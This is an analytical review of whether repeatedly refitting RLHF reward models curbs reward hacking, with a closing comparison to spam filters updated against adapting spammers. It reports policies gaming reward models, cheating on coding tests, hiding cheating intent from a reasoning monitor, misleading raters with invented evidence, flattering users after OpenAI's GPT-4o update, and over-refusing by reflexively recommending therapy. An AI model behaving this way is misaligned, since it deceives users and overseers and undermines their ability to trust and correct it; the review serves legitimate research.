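Adding more than about 1,000 of these pairs made the final policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfitted because the attacking responses were too similar to one another. Too little variety could also have been a problem for Baldo and colleagues, who added 15,000 pairs built around 20 flaws, but they did not test smaller amounts.

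The two studies looked at different kinds of exploit, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether retraining can eliminate known exploits. Gibberish is a gross failure that a second reward model can often detect. Asking three questions in one reply is a mild fault that raters may sometimes even reward, so reward models fitted to similar labels are likely to share the error. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses responses that every reward model wrongly scores highly. They also found that policies over-optimised in the ordinary way often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. After two rounds, their attack could no longer find gross failures, but the quirks that ordinary training encourages may have remained.

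### One refit compared with a detector

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, directly measured how much exploitation one refit removes. They trained a model to find exploits in a fixed reward model, and a competing detector to catch them from the reward model's internal activations. They then trained new policies against the unchanged reward model, but reduced the reward for any response the detector flagged. For comparison, they refitted the reward model once on the same exploits and trained policies against the refitted model without the detector.

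The table gives their results for a policy with 8 billion parameters.

| Measure | Before training | Original reward model | Refitted reward model | Original with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average response length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheats on coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

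The refit undid about three quarters of the increase in the first two exploits and just under half of the increase in cheating. Results for two other policies were similar. This is the clearest evidence that retraining on known exploits reduces them. The table can't show whether the policy compensated by using other exploits more, because the researchers chose all three measures in advance. In the first experiment, the policy's helpfulness score was lower with the refitted reward model (70.4) than with the original (79.2) or with the detector (78.6).

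Beigi and colleagues explain the detector's advantage by calling a retrained reward model "a one-time fix that the policy can eventually route around". Their experiment does not establish this, because the detector also stayed fixed while the new policies trained. The detector may have done better because it had trained against an opponent that was learning to evade it, or because the activations contain information that the final score leaves out.

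### Refitting before every policy update

Each of these reward models went through only one or two refits. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) refitted its reward model before every policy update. The policy was a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, and the reward model scored each video in a compressed, partly finished form. With a fixed reward model and no safeguards, the policy over-optimised very quickly. Its videos blurred after about 15 updates and had collapsed by the 100th.

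In each cycle, the researchers updated the scoring part of the reward model ten times, using newly generated videos, and then updated the generator once. The reward model learned to score a good real video above both a poorer real one and a generated one. Nobody rated the generated videos, which automatically counted as worse in every comparison, as the attacking responses did in Bukharin and colleagues' training pairs.

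Even this schedule did not prevent collapse. The share of videos with substantial movement rose from 68% before training to 90% after 100 generator updates, but fell to 19% after 550. Scores for consistency between frames rose as movement declined, because a video with no movement is perfectly consistent.

Training had always pushed the generator towards a fixed high score that it never reached. Su and colleagues then changed it to stop pushing once a generated video scored as high as a real video for the same prompt, which happened on 44% of updates. They also added an "anchor" that kept the internal features of generated videos close to those of the real ones.

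Each version was trained for 100 more updates from the same checkpoint. The share of videos with movement ended at 57% with frequent refits alone, 69% with the first change, and between 82% and 87% with both changes (the paper's tables give different figures). The full method also raised the total score on a standard video benchmark from 83.96 to 84.92, but image quality fell below that of the original generator.

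The full method ran for only about 200 generator updates, and the version that eventually collapsed was still producing plenty of movement after that many updates. The comparison from a common checkpoint shows that the changes helped, but not that they would keep working for 550 updates.

In Asghari and colleagues' experiments, frequent refits worked well, but every refit added new judgements from a simulated rater much larger than the policy. The video generator's reward model received new outputs but no new judgements of them. Its collapse suggests that refitting more often is of limited use when the labels contain no new information about quality.

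### Whether exploitation becomes harder to see

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* raises the more serious objection that, if the policy and reward model keep adapting to each other through repeated repair, they may settle into a "newly obfuscated equilibrium of reward hacking". The reward model would stop penalizing the policy's responses and the policy would stop changing, but the responses would still exploit errors that neither training the policy nor refitting the reward model reveals.

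Refitting a reward model can raise the share of exploits that raters cannot recognise, even if the policy conceals nothing, because it removes only the exploits they can recognise. Suppose a policy uses ten exploits and raters can recognise eight of them. A perfect refit removes those eight. The number of exploits falls from ten to two, but the share that raters cannot recognise rises from 20% to 100%. The developer is better off overall, but can learn less about the remaining problems from further labels.

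According to the stronger version, repair makes the policy hide exploits it would otherwise have used openly. The survey's best evidence is an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) with models that write out their reasoning before acting. A monitor that read this reasoning was good at catching models that cheated on coding tasks. When the researchers made the monitor part of the reward, models could learn to leave their intentions out of the reasoning and keep cheating.

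That result applies only partly to reward models. The monitor penalised the policy for stating its intention to cheat, and the policy could stop stating it while still cheating. A reward model usually scores the final response, where the exploit and its visible sign are often the same thing, as when a reply opens with "Okay". Faults such as confident false claims are more distinct from their visible signs, and a policy could learn to remove only the signs.

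Dynalize comes closest to Baker and colleagues' set-up, because the policy trains directly against the judge's verdicts. The five entries about unrequested explanations would make sense if the policy kept finding versions that the judge did not yet penalise, but a repetitive proposer would produce the same list. The steady benchmark scores from three language models are evidence against the policy hiding faults on a large scale, at least faults that language models can recognise.

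The retrained counselling model is not evidence of a hidden equilibrium, because its policy over-optimised openly and the decline showed on the benchmark. Frequent refitting did bring the video generator to a state that scored better on some measures and much worse on another, but anyone who watched the videos could see the damage.

The experiment by Bukharin and colleagues is harder to interpret. Their attack stopped finding exploits after two rounds, which would happen if the reward model had become sound, but also if both reward models scored the remaining exploits highly. Independent judges found that policies stayed good for longer, which suggests a real improvement, but those judges were also language models and could have missed the same exploits.

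The survey recommends avoiding such an equilibrium by using either human preference data from outside the loop or adversarial competition between the policy and the evaluator. The evidence for human data is stronger. Competition finds errors on which two models differ, while a new human judgement can also correct an error they share. However, none of these four studies refitted a reward model on new human labels of the policy's responses. Their labels came from older reward models, language-model judges or the assumption that the policy's own output was worse.

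## Refitting with human raters in real training runs

Developers have refitted reward models on new human labels since at least 2017, but usually to build a better model rather than to test whether refitting works. Few trained a matching policy without refits for comparison. The best-documented runs with human raters date from 2017 to 2023 and used models far weaker than current ones.

### Collecting labels once or throughout training

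When Christiano and colleagues stopped updating their reward model and got the endless Pong volleys, software that read the true scores supplied the labels instead of people. They averaged three runs of each Atari game with 5,500 labels, and five runs of each simulated robot with 700. The comparison is therefore good evidence for updating the reward model, but not for updating it with human labels. The researchers attributed the result to the agent reaching new situations as it learned, while the reward model had captured only part of the true reward.

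In separate runs, people supplied labels throughout training, and the labeling took between 30 minutes and five hours per task. On the simulated robots, a human label was 50% to 100% as useful as a simulated one. On the Atari games, 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. The researchers suspected that mistakes and uneven timing made the human labels less useful. When contractors label in bursts, many labels cover a short stretch of the agent's learning and few cover the rest. One simulated robot made irregular progress because a contractor departed from the usual schedule.

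*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports a comparison of fixed and refitted reward models, using human labels and a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 as the policy. Raters chose the best of four responses. The fixed reward model was trained only on labels for the original model's responses. The other was fitted before policy training began, then refitted 19 times during a run of 2 million responses. Each refit restarted the reward model's training, using all the labels collected so far, while the policy continued training without a restart.

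Not counting the initial batch, raters supplied three quarters of the run's planned labels in the first half of training.

| Task | Labels | Raters preferred the policy with refits |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story cheerfully | 5,000 | 50% |
| Continuing a story with vivid description | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summarising news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

(The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts.)

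Refitting made no difference to the two style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks need very little data. They also held the style policies to a KL divergence of 6 or 10 nats, so the policies' responses may have stayed close to those the first reward model was trained on.

The advantage on summaries is uncertain because each percentage compares only one training run with one other. Each covers 1,024 posts or articles, so the standard error is only about 1.6 points, but that leaves out the large variation between runs. On the Reddit posts, the policy with 60,000 labels won only 40% of the time against a policy with 30,000. More labels should not make a policy worse, so chance can apparently move a result by ten points or more. The two summarising tasks agree, so refitting probably has a real benefit, but its size is unclear.

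### The case for batches

Despite these results, Ziegler and colleagues planned to collect labels in large batches from then on and freeze the reward model between batches, partly for engineering reasons. Labelling, reward-model fitting and policy training ran as one system, so a bug in any part could break the whole run, and the researchers could hardly change one part without changing the others.

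Quality control was the other difficulty. The labelling company, Scale AI, mixed questions with agreed answers into the raters' work to find careless raters. These questions used responses from the original model, so a rater could tell them apart once the policy had changed. And by the time the company identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. Collecting labels in batches allows time to check them before they are used, but it lengthens the interval between refits.

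One accident shows another advantage of stopping between rounds. A programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The policy still wrote fluent English, but it was now trained to produce the text raters liked least. Raters had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. The raters could see what the policy was writing but could not stop the run, so the researchers proposed giving them a way to do so.

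### Weekly refits at Anthropic

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe refitting on a roughly weekly schedule. Crowdworkers held conversations with Anthropic's models, most of which had 52 billion parameters, and chose the better of two replies at every turn. The labels on helpfulness came from three kinds of model:

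- 44,000 comparisons of replies from the starting model
- 52,000 comparisons that included replies chosen by a reward model, usually the best of 16
- 22,000 comparisons of replies from trained policies, which the researchers replaced about once a week for around five weeks

In each round they combined the new labels with the old ones, fitted a new reward model and trained a new policy. This resembles the design that later did best in Wolf and colleagues' simulations. They also worried that trained policies produce too narrow a range of replies to learn from, so they gave the crowdworkers several policies at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training.

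The reward model was refitted because it became less reliable as replies improved. Its scores predicted the crowdworkers' choices well on ordinary pairs. But even after the final reward model was fitted to all the labels, its accuracy still fell from 74% on held-out pairs from the starting model to 70% on pairs from the best-of-16 stage and 67% on pairs from the trained policies.

Bai and colleagues give three reasons for such a decline in accuracy: good replies are harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and two good replies tend to have similar scores. New labels directly address only the shortage of data. If two replies are almost equally good, raters will split nearly evenly and no reward model can predict their choices. Falling accuracy alone therefore does not show that the reward model is falling behind the policy.

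Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to earlier ones trained without the new labels. But the newer policies also had about 20% more labels and better training settings, so the researchers ran a fairer test. Using identical settings, they trained one policy with the 44,000 labels for the starting model's responses and another with the same number of labels drawn evenly from all three kinds of model. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed labels.

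This is the strongest evidence from these runs that newer labels are more useful than the same number of old ones. It does not measure the benefit of weekly refits, because only a third of the mixed labels came from that stage. Another third came from selecting among the starting model's replies, without training a policy. The researchers also think their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which may partly explain why later labels helped. Each side of the comparison was a single run.

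The final reward model still scored the policy far too high. Bai and colleagues found this by converting its scores into Elo ratings and comparing them with ratings based on crowdworkers' choices between versions of the policy from different points in training. Much of the discrepancy arose because in training the policy added one reply to a conversation that other models had written, whereas crowdworkers talked with the policy from the beginning. New labels on the policy's replies do not remove this difference unless the training prompts also change.

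The researchers published this analysis only for the final policies. A gap remained after about five weeks of refits. The gap test depends on whether that gap was widening or narrowing, which can't be determined without the same figures for earlier rounds.

### Successive versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeekMath

Meta's researchers took a similar approach on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports five successive versions of a chat model trained with human preferences, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Before training each new version, they collected labels on responses from the latest one, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on kinds of response missing from its training data.

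To save money, the researchers first compared candidate versions using scores from their latest reward models. They also checked these scores against a more general reward model, trained on varied public preference data, in case the scores drifted away from human preferences. They saw no drift and suggested that the repeated updates might be preventing it. This remained a hypothesis because they had no series of policies trained against an old reward model for comparison.

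The win rate against ChatGPT rose from version to version when Meta's own reward models judged the responses, but the researchers acknowledge that this measure may favour their model. The advantage was smaller with GPT-4 as the judge, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

The third version was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. The researchers had trained it on the best responses from the version immediately before it, and they later added the best responses from all earlier versions. A policy can lose a minor skill while its average quality rises, so it could still pass the round-to-round test. Keeping old data may therefore matter for the policy as well as for the reward model.

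*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes refitting the reward model for a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers expected the old reward model to become inadequate as the policy improved, so they continued training it on the policy's new responses, mixed with 10% of older data. They also kept training the policy, and at each round they reset the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy. The penalty therefore limited how far the policy moved within a round, but not over several rounds.

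Wolf and colleagues' simulations supported the opposite choices, keeping all the labels and restarting the policy. These choices may matter less in mathematics, because a developer can check a final answer against the known one instead of relying on a rater's impression. The trained DeepSeekMath model scored higher than its starting model on every benchmark, but this comparison measures the effect of reinforcement learning as a whole, not of the refits alone.

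Such reports can show that a new version is better than the last one, and if people compare the two directly, this fairly applies the round-to-round test. They can't show how good the new version would have been without a refit. Between versions, the developer may add labels, replace raters, change the training settings and train for longer, and any of these could produce the improvement. Published versions are also the successful ones, since a developer who refits and gets a worse policy may discard it without ever giving it a version number.

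*RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits the Anthropic and Meta projects with demonstrating that repeated refits can significantly improve performance. In the projects' reports, only Bai and colleagues' test with equal numbers of labels establishes this. *RLHF Workflow* notes that outsiders have only partial access to the models, data and training details, so they cannot easily run the missing comparison.

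A developer could run this experiment at modest cost. At the start of one round, the developer would train a second policy against the old reward model, with the same settings and number of steps, and ask raters to compare its responses with those of the policy trained against the refitted model. The developer could also train a third policy against a reward model given the same number of new labels, all on the original policy's responses. This would separate the benefit of labeling newer responses from the benefit of having more labels.

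### Rewards that need no refit

Since 2025, some developers have avoided the problem on tasks with checkable answers by using verifiable rewards, which come from a fixed test, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rules that rewarded correct answers and the required format. It used no learned reward model because its developers found that one "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training, according to a passage quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

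DeepSeek also decided against process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only its answer. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* explains that steps are hard to define and judge, that a learned model for scoring them is prone to exploitation, and that the model would need a retraining pipeline. The company gave this last reason about a year after describing a way to refit reward models for mathematics.

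A correct answer stays correct however much the policy changes, so a check for correctness doesn't go out of date as a reward model does. But the check can still be too narrow. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that checking only the final answer gives full marks to a policy that guesses it or invents the reasoning. If that matters, the developer has to improve the check, which is a kind of manual refit.

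Verifiable rewards also leave out much of what people want from a language model. The full DeepSeek-R1 model received an additional reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced its measured performance but made its answers easier to read. Its developers also trained it on about 200,000 examples unrelated to reasoning, to improve abilities such as writing and role-play, alongside about 600,000 reasoning examples. No fixed rule can determine which of two counselling replies is kinder, so developers who train policies on such tasks still need human labels, a learned reward model or a language model as judge.

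### When the raters are wrong

Each of these refits depends on the assumption that new labels are right, or at least that their errors cancel out. Christiano and colleagues built this assumption into their reward model by supposing that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, but errors that most raters make in the same direction do not cancel out.

Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarization policy, trained with 60,000 labels and regular refits of the reward model, had learned to copy. It took 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts whole from the source, and 98% in its summaries of news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. They preferred the first three sentences of the source, copied unchanged, just as strongly.

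Copying has an advantage in accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 and 29 of the copying policy's to be accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. But the raters were instructed to penalise inaccuracy and told nothing about copying, and a rater can work fast by mainly looking for copied sentences. The researchers concluded that the raters were judging something other than the quality the researchers intended. Fitting the reward model twenty times, mostly on labels that included the policy's latest responses, had not corrected this.

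The raters for Bai and colleagues often preferred replies that contained web addresses, even when the addresses did not work. The raters could have clicked to check, but the researchers had not expected them to do much fact-checking. When the researchers were first selecting raters, about 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of the data, so a few people's habits could influence the reward model considerably.

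The same project had a problem that more labels would not have solved. Early policies recommended therapy or professional help in response to any hint of displeasure, and the researchers concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness. They had collected harmlessness labels by asking crowdworkers to provoke the model and pick the more harmful of two replies. These labels identified replies to avoid, but after the first turn they included no good examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. If a flat refusal counts as the least harmful reply, more labels of this kind only confirm that ranking. The researchers partly corrected the balance by training on more requests for help, and they planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply in future.

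On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw it three days later. On 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

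Users' ratings are ideal for a refit in that they are plentiful, recent and about the model people are actually using. But people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's trials with a small group of users had gone well, presumably for the same reason. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its release checks included no specific test for flattery. OpenAI had combined several changes in one update, so its account cannot show how much of the effect came from the ratings.

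### Policies that mislead their raters

Anyone who looks for copied sentences and broken links can find them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training also makes wrong answers harder to recognise. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter policy answered a two-option question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a policy of the same size wrote programs.

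The researchers trained the question-answering policy against one of two reward models, one fitted to careful human judgements of such arguments and the other to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgements to fit a reward model for programs. Instead, they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had found that people typically checked programs with two or three simple tests.

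They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers to 250 questions from each task. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval of answers | Rise in approval of wrong answers | Wrong judgements, before and after training |
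|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, careful judgements | 6.0 points | 24.1 points | 42.9% and 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 23.5 points | 40.8% and 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 18.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% |

The raters approved more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The third column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. With the reward model based on careful judgements, raters accepted 41.0% of these wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards, which is more than the 50% expected from random guessing. Most of the differences are too large to be sampling error alone, though a 6-point rise on 250 questions could be.

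The raters' comments suggest how this happened. The trained policy defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and with consistent arguments that contained subtle errors. Its programs had fewer of the faults people usually look for and were harder to read. Some were only partly correct but still passed every test the rater wrote.

The three-minute time limit forced raters to rely heavily on the policy's argument. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, so reading one in that time would mean reading more than 1,200 words a minute. The answer key came from three to five people working without a time limit. The experiment shows what can happen when raters lack the time to check, which is common in commercial labelling, but raters with an hour per question might have noticed the errors.

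In the mathematical models of refitting, labels in round 4 are as good as labels in round 1. But if one round of training raises the rate at which raters accept wrong answers from 41% to 65%, as in Wen and colleagues' study, the labels for the next refit will be worse than those for the first fit, even with the same raters. Wen and colleagues did not refit anything, however, and they recorded verdicts on single answers rather than choices between two.

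### Why refitting more often leaves a shared error in place

The total error in a reward model's score has two parts. If r is the score of a response, h the score that would best predict the raters' choices and q its true quality, all on one scale, then

r − q = (r − h) + (h − q)

Refitting reduces r − h, the difference between the reward model and the raters. It doesn't affect h − q, the difference between the raters and the truth, because the labels contain information about q only through the raters' choices.

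Suppose raters prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a plain correct one in 60 pairs out of 100. As in the "Okay" example, the best-fitting bonus is about 0.4, here with a standard error of 0.2. If further refits bring the total to 10,000 pairs and raters still choose the wrong answer 60% of the time, the extra labels reduce the standard error to 0.02, but the bonus stays at about 0.4 and the reward model still favors the wrong answer.

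If persuasive wrong answers make up 5% of the policy's responses at the start and the KL coefficient β is 0.1, training to the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty raises their share to about 75%. Refitting more often would not change that figure, because the reward model already predicts the raters' judgments perfectly.

Such a system would also appear to keep pace, just as one does in a simulation where the rater shares the reward model's errors. Developers normally measure quality by asking raters, and on that measure the system passes all three tests even as correct answers become rare.

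Wen and colleagues' programming experiment comes close to this situation. Their simple reward had a correlation of 0.59 with one rater's verdict, compared with 0.63 for a second rater's verdict and 0.49 for actual correctness. Refitting a reward model on these raters' verdicts, even every hour, could have made it only slightly better at predicting them, and would not have made the verdicts match correctness more closely.

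Correcting a shared error requires different labels. A developer can give raters more time, tell them to penalise a fault they have been overlooking, run more thorough tests on programs, or ask specialists to check a sample of the answers that raters approved. The reward model must still be refitted to learn from the better labels, and a short refit interval lets it do so sooner. If the developer has 50,000 old labels that reward copying and adds 5,000 that penalise it, the old ones will dominate the fit unless the developer removes them or gives them less weight.

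## Spam filters updated against adapting spammers

Spam filtering is a useful case for checking whether regular updates keep up with an opponent who adapts to them. Developers have been updating spam filters against people who earn money by getting past them for more than twenty years, much longer than any documented series of reward-model refits. Spam is also easier to label correctly than persuasive wrong answers, because most people can recognise most spam when they see it.

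### Six releases of one filter

SpamAssassin is a widely used free spam filter. Its developers write rules by hand, each checking for one sign of spam, such as a deliberate misspelling of "Viagra". Every rule that matches adds to the message's score, and the filter marks the message as spam if the total passes a threshold, usually 5.

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) ran six releases of SpamAssassin, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The messages came from the Spam Archive, which collects mail sent to spam traps (addresses set up only to attract spam). The researchers switched off every rule that relied on outside information, such as blacklists of known senders, because old copies were not always available. So their results cover only rules about a message's own text and headers.

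The developers changed a large part of the rule set each time. Release 3.0.0, for example, dropped 315 of the previous 591 rules and added 187 new ones.

Guerra and colleagues identified the filter release with the most rules matching each message. Every release except the oldest, which had no predecessor to compare it with, did best on spam from the year before it came out. Release 3.2.0, from January 2007, was the best of the six for more than 65% of spam from 2006 but for less than 30% of spam from 2007. They concluded that spammers start to drop tactics as soon as a new release detects them.

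That explanation may be right, but the same pattern could appear even if spammers ignored SpamAssassin. Developers write rules to fit the spam they already have, so the rules fit less well when spam later changes for any reason.

The drop from 65% to 30% also measures the release's rank, not how much spam it caught. Release 3.3.0 was in the same comparison, and its developers had seen two more years of spam. If both releases caught a message from 2007 but 3.3.0 matched one more rule, the message counted only for 3.3.0.

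A change in the archive may also explain part of the drop. Wang, Irani and Pu (2014) studied the same archive in *Is Email Business Dying?* and report that one trap had a wildcard address, which received more and more spam during 2006, most of it duplicates. The archive's owner later disabled it. Guerra and colleagues noticed that the 2006 spam had peculiarities that soon disappeared, and some of these may have disappeared with the trap.

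Guerra and colleagues also sorted the messages into four clusters according to which releases marked them as spam. Weighting the clusters by size gives an approximate catch rate for each release across the whole archive.

| Release | Year | Share of all messages marked as spam |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4.3 | 2002 | 30% |
| 2.6.4 | 2003 | 39% |
| 3.0.0 | 2004 | 35% |
| 3.1.0 | 2005 | 44% |
| 3.2.0 | 2007 | 80% |
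| 3.3.0 | 2009 | 87% |

These rates understate what the complete filter would have caught, because the developers chose the threshold assuming that blacklists would add to the score. The later releases also had an advantage, since most of the archive already existed when their developers wrote the rules. The archive contains no legitimate mail, so the study cannot show whether later releases that caught more spam also blocked more legitimate messages.

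Updating sometimes made the filter worse. The releases of 2002 and 2003 caught about a fifth of the messages in one cluster. The next three releases caught 2% or less, and release 3.3.0 caught all of them. In another cluster, release 3.2.0 caught a third of the messages and 3.3.0 caught none.

Guerra and colleagues suspect that spammers were exploiting such a gap in 2010, when the share of spam that version 3.2.0 handled best began to rise again. The filter in Dalvi and colleagues' simulated game had a similar weakness, because it kept no lasting record of the words spammers had used. Guerra and colleagues suggest running old and new filters together.

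### Tactics that vanished and tactics that spread

Guerra and colleagues also compared how common each tactic was before and after SpamAssassin began to detect it. Most tactics became rarer, but some spread. The table gives examples from both extremes.

| Sign of spam | Detected from | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook-style message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
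| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Sender's address ends in numbers | 2002 | 19% | 6% |
| Subject line in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Sending computer gives four numbers as its name | 2007 | 2% | 9% |
| Drug names | 2009 | 1% | 8% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |

A spammer can easily stop writing subject lines in capitals, but may find it harder to change how the sending computer identifies itself. Spammers were moving to networks of hijacked computers in this period, and home computers often identify themselves by a numeric address, so these addresses could have become more common in spam for reasons unrelated to filtering.

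Pu and Webb had already described both outcomes in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006). They called a tactic extinct if it fell to zero or nearly zero during their study, and co-existent if it lasted to the end even though the filter could detect it. In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman repeated the study on a different set of 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007 and reported both sets of results.

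| Trend | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 236 tests (48%) | 316 tests (51%) |
| Co-existent | 64 tests (13%) | 197 tests (31%) |
| Complex (mixed or highly variable) | 195 tests (39%) | 111 tests (18%) |

About half of the tactics died out in both studies, but the second result does little to confirm the first. Pu and Webb did not publish their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman had to write their own. They counted a tactic as extinct if it was consistently absent, even if it had never been common. The studies also used different versions of SpamAssassin, whose tests only partly overlap.

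It is also hard to establish that filters caused a tactic to disappear. Pu and Webb found that the use of HTML code to disguise words rose in 2003 and slowly declined from the end of that year. They attributed the decline to filters, and Guerra and colleagues considered this explanation confirmed because SpamAssassin's rules against the trick first appeared in release 3.0.0, in 2004. But the decline had begun before that release. Other filters may have caused it, or spammers may have had some other reason to use the trick less.

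*The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (jmason.ie, 2005), by a SpamAssassin developer, follows a single rule that looked for a particular format in the marker separating the parts of a message. The rule matched 17% of a large spam collection and no legitimate mail. It entered SpamAssassin's public source code in May 2004 and reached ordinary users in September, so any reaction by spammers should have followed one of those dates.

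The rule's effectiveness stayed about level for the four months before its release. It declined a little more after the release, but very slowly, and the rule was still catching a good portion of spam in May 2005. The developer chose this rule to show that a successful rule can last, so it may not be typical, but it shows that publishing a rule doesn't necessarily make it useless.

### Why spammers kept sending spam that filters caught

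By 2010, almost half the spam in the archive belonged to a cluster that the two newest SpamAssassin releases caught at least 99% of the time. Release 3.2.0 had been able to detect this cluster since 2007. Another 20% or so was older spam that every release caught fairly well. If all spammers had adapted to the newest filter, both kinds should have nearly disappeared.

Guerra and colleagues attribute this to spammers being at different stages of development. Some adopt new tricks early, while others use old bulk-mailing software, don't know the new tricks or still believe the old ones work. The developer who tracked the single rule suspected many spammers used pirated software and could not get updates. He also thought SpamAssassin was a minor target compared with large providers such as AOL, so spammers had little reason to study it.

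Old spam can also remain worth sending. Not every mail server runs the newest filter, and a message that most filters block may still be profitable if sending another million copies costs almost nothing. The spam traps would record all of these copies, because they collect spam whether or not it would have reached anyone's inbox.

The archive cannot show how much harm spam did, because a spammer who sends ten million messages that every filter blocks affects the figures more than one who sends a thousand that all get through. A minority of successful spammers could have adapted quickly while the average hardly changed.

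Disguising a message can also backfire. Once a filter has a rule for a strange spelling of a drug's name, that spelling is easier to detect than the ordinary one, because legitimate mail rarely contains it. In a 2004 talk, Graham-Cumming reported that 80% of spam used some kind of trickery, but that spam without any was increasing. Some spammers may therefore have done better by dropping their tricks than by inventing new ones.

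### How quickly spam changes

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether spam changes quickly. In *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group* (2003), a message to the Anti-Spam Research Group's mailing list, Terry Sullivan reported that spam changed "*very* slowly," based on about 2,500 spam messages from two and a half years.

Guerra and colleagues summarise an analysis that Sullivan presented in 2004. He recorded which SpamAssassin rules each message matched, then used principal component analysis, which finds a few combinations of features that account for most of the differences between messages. One combination, which accounted for 70% of the variation, was stable over time, and another, which accounted for 16%, changed. Sullivan concluded that the volatility of spam was a myth.

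Juntunen (2004), in *Re: spambayes-dev Digest*, analyzed only his own spam, all of which he had saved since late 2000, using a single version of SpamAssassin. That version could only detect tricks for which someone had already written a rule, so the analysis would not have shown a new trick as a change.

Montanaro (2004), discussing the development of another filter on the same mailing list, objected that accounting for 86% of the variation is not the same as catching 86% of spam, and that a useful filter has to catch more than 99%. Juntunen agreed, replying that the most common feature of his collection would stop only about 37% of it. He suggested using stable features to remove the crudest spam before a more selective filter took over.

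Montanaro's objection matters because a small change can get a message past a filter, so spam can change slowly on average and still escape. Suppose a filter has a threshold of 5 and a message matches four rules worth 1.5 points each. The message scores 6, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer edits the message to avoid one rule, the score falls to 4.5 and the message gets through, even though it still matches the other three.

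The wording of spam changes much faster than its structure. In 2004, a filter analyst at Microsoft timed a campaign with the subject line "Dan Rather must be fired!" at nine days, and Microsoft's *How long does a spam run last, anyways?* (2006) puts the usual length at about a week. Those words would soon have stopped helping a filter catch spam, while a rule about the format of the message might have worked for a year.

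Wang and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion from Sullivan. They analysed 5.5 million messages that the Spam Archive had collected over 15 years, and described the spam business as "not dying but more capricious". They mostly examined subject matter and delivery routes. Business news was the most common topic until 2004, the top topic then changed often until 2011, and messages about the recipient's accounts were the most common towards the end. The average number of computers that a message passed through rose from two in 1998 to almost eight in 2013.

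Sullivan and Wang et al. could both be right, since they measured different things. A spammer who switches from selling software to selling pills changes the topic completely but may use the same program to build and send the messages. Neither study tested how well one year's filter would have caught the next year's spam, which determines how often a filter needs updating.

### Filters left without updates

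Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, tested a filter that learned from labelled messages instead of using hand-written rules. They used two people's mail, one collection covering eight months and the other eleven. They trained the filter on one month of mail at a time, going progressively further back, and always tested it on the most recent month.

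The error is the chance that the filter rates a random legitimate message as more likely to be spam than a random spam message. For the first mailbox, the error was 0.02% with training data from the month before the test and between 0.1% and 0.2% with data six or seven months old. For the second, it rose from about 0.015% to 0.025%, which is well within the margin of error.

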